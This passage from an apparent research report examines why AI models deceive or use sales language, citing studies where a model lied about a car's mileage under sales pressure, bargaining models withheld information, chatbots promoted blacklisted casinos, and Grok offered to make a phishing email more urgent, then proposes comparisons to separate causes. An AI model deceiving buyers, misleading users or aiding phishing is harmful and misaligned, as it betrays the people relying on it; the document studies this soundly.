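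*DecepEval* (2026) compared nine models under neutral conditions and under conditions that encouraged deception. Every model was more deceptive when deception was encouraged, and some that had seemed honest under neutral conditions changed so much that the ranking of the models reversed. Honest behaviour in a neutral test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave when used for sales.

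In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro played the seller of a used car that had done 150,000 km but was advertised as having done 90,000. When the buyer asked about the mileage, the model answered "just 90,000 km" and called this fantastic. The researchers had given it a strong incentive and permissive instructions, so the answer shows what the model will do under pressure to sell, not what it does by default.

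In the bargaining tests in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), all five models scored below the midpoint of a five-level honesty scale when they knew more than the other side. One judge rated them as rarely lying outright but often making misleading claims or withholding useful information. Human negotiators also withhold some facts, so the models may have scored low partly because they were playing the role as people usually do.

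### Gambling advice

The effects of training text and live search are hardest to separate when the subject is gambling. In the European investigation by Peigné and Portocarrero, three-quarters of the chatbots' replies recommended gambling sites without a European licence. Assistants that give such answers are often complying with a bad request. Many of the prompts in the European investigation practically asked for unlicensed sites, for example by requesting casinos that don't check a customer's age. All six prompts in one UK test were about unlicensed casinos, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026).

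Other prompts did not ask for anything illegal. When reporters in Greece asked ChatGPT for online casinos with the "best bonuses and fast payouts", it listed ten, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. The answer could harm someone who assumed the casinos were safe.

Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, told the reporters that training data was the cause. He argued that illegal operators publish so many promotional pages that models learn "the marketing language of illegal gambling as a primary dialect". Microsoft said that its assistant, Copilot, uses information from various websites, which suggests that it searches the web live. Neither Dimas nor Microsoft offered a test of the explanation.

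Gemini described casinos without identity checks as "a popular trend in 2026", which suggests that the claim came from live search rather than training data. The investigation was published in early March 2026. A model trained months earlier would have had little text about that year, but a casino page found by search might well have the year in its heading. This is not proof, because an assistant usually has access to the date and could have added the year itself.

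Repeating the questions with search off would show how much of this depends on live search. Post-training also matters, since Claude was the chatbot most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos even though its developer presumably crawls much the same web as its competitors.

### Sales language

The chatbots also used promotional language in the casino answers, describing unlicensed sites as "secure and fast" and "great for novice gamblers". Meta AI called casinos with no identification checks the "Holy Grail!" In the Reuters test, Grok offered, without being asked, to make its phishing email more urgent, and suggested the line "Click now to act before it's too late!"

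The source-aware account predicts urgency in a phishing email and enthusiasm on a page about casino bonuses, because such language is typical of those texts. The same language would be more surprising in a dentist's notice about new opening hours. A researcher could ask an assistant for many such notices, have its base model write others from a heading such as "Notice to patients", and count the sales phrases per thousand words in each set. If the assistant used more, post-training would be the likely cause. If the base model used more, the habit would come from pretraining, and post-training would have reduced it.

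*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that post-training aimed at persuasion could make models substantially more persuasive in conversations about politics. In one method, the model wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The study's "base" models were already fine-tuned for dialogue or were finished commercial products, so its results show the effect of extra training for persuasion, not the difference between an assistant and a base model in the sense used here.

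Choosing among replies can have a large effect even if the model that writes them never changes. Suppose that a share s of a model's replies contain a false deadline and that the chooser always prefers such a reply. With twelve independent replies to choose from, the share of chosen replies with a false deadline is

1 − (1 − s)¹²

If s is 2%, the result is about 22%. The true figure would be lower, because no chooser prefers false deadlines every time. But the calculation shows that rewarding persuasion can make a rare habit common, much as training for sales success can. Most developers do not train their assistants to persuade people about politics, but they do train them on human preferences. If people like enthusiastic answers, this training could make an assistant's language more promotional without any influence from spam.

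### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues for separating deceptive behaviour from the origin of the goal or strategy behind it. In experiments with guessing games and simulated stock trading, some behaviour that looked deceptive did not have the cause one would expect. Each possible cause of fraud, manipulation and sales language needs its own comparison.

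| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Base model and finished assistant | The behaviour is more common in the assistant |
| Live search | The same assistant with search on and off | The behaviour mostly disappears with search off |
| Operator instructions | The same assistant with and without a sales goal | The behaviour appears mainly with the goal |
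| Low-quality commercial text | Models trained with and without it, then given the same post-training | The behaviour is more common in the model trained with it |

Comparisons between models have to keep everything the same except the factor being tested. Mai and colleagues compared OpenAI's o4-mini with a version that could search the web, and the searching version gave slightly less usable help with fraud. They could not tell whether search was responsible, because OpenAI may also have added safeguards to that version. When a base model is compared with an assistant, the base model would need sample conversations before each question, and the assistant should get the same ones.

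Only the last comparison tests commercial text directly, because a difference between a base model and its assistant does not show which pretraining text mattered. The comparison should also vary the operator's instructions, since scam text might affect an assistant only when it has a reason to deceive. For example, two models, one trained with scam pages and one without, might each invent a deadline in 2% of conversations under neutral instructions. If a sales goal raises the rate to 20% in the first model and 12% in the second, the scam pages add (20 − 2) − (12 − 2), or 8 percentage points, to the effect of the sales goal. A test with only neutral instructions would have found no difference between the models.
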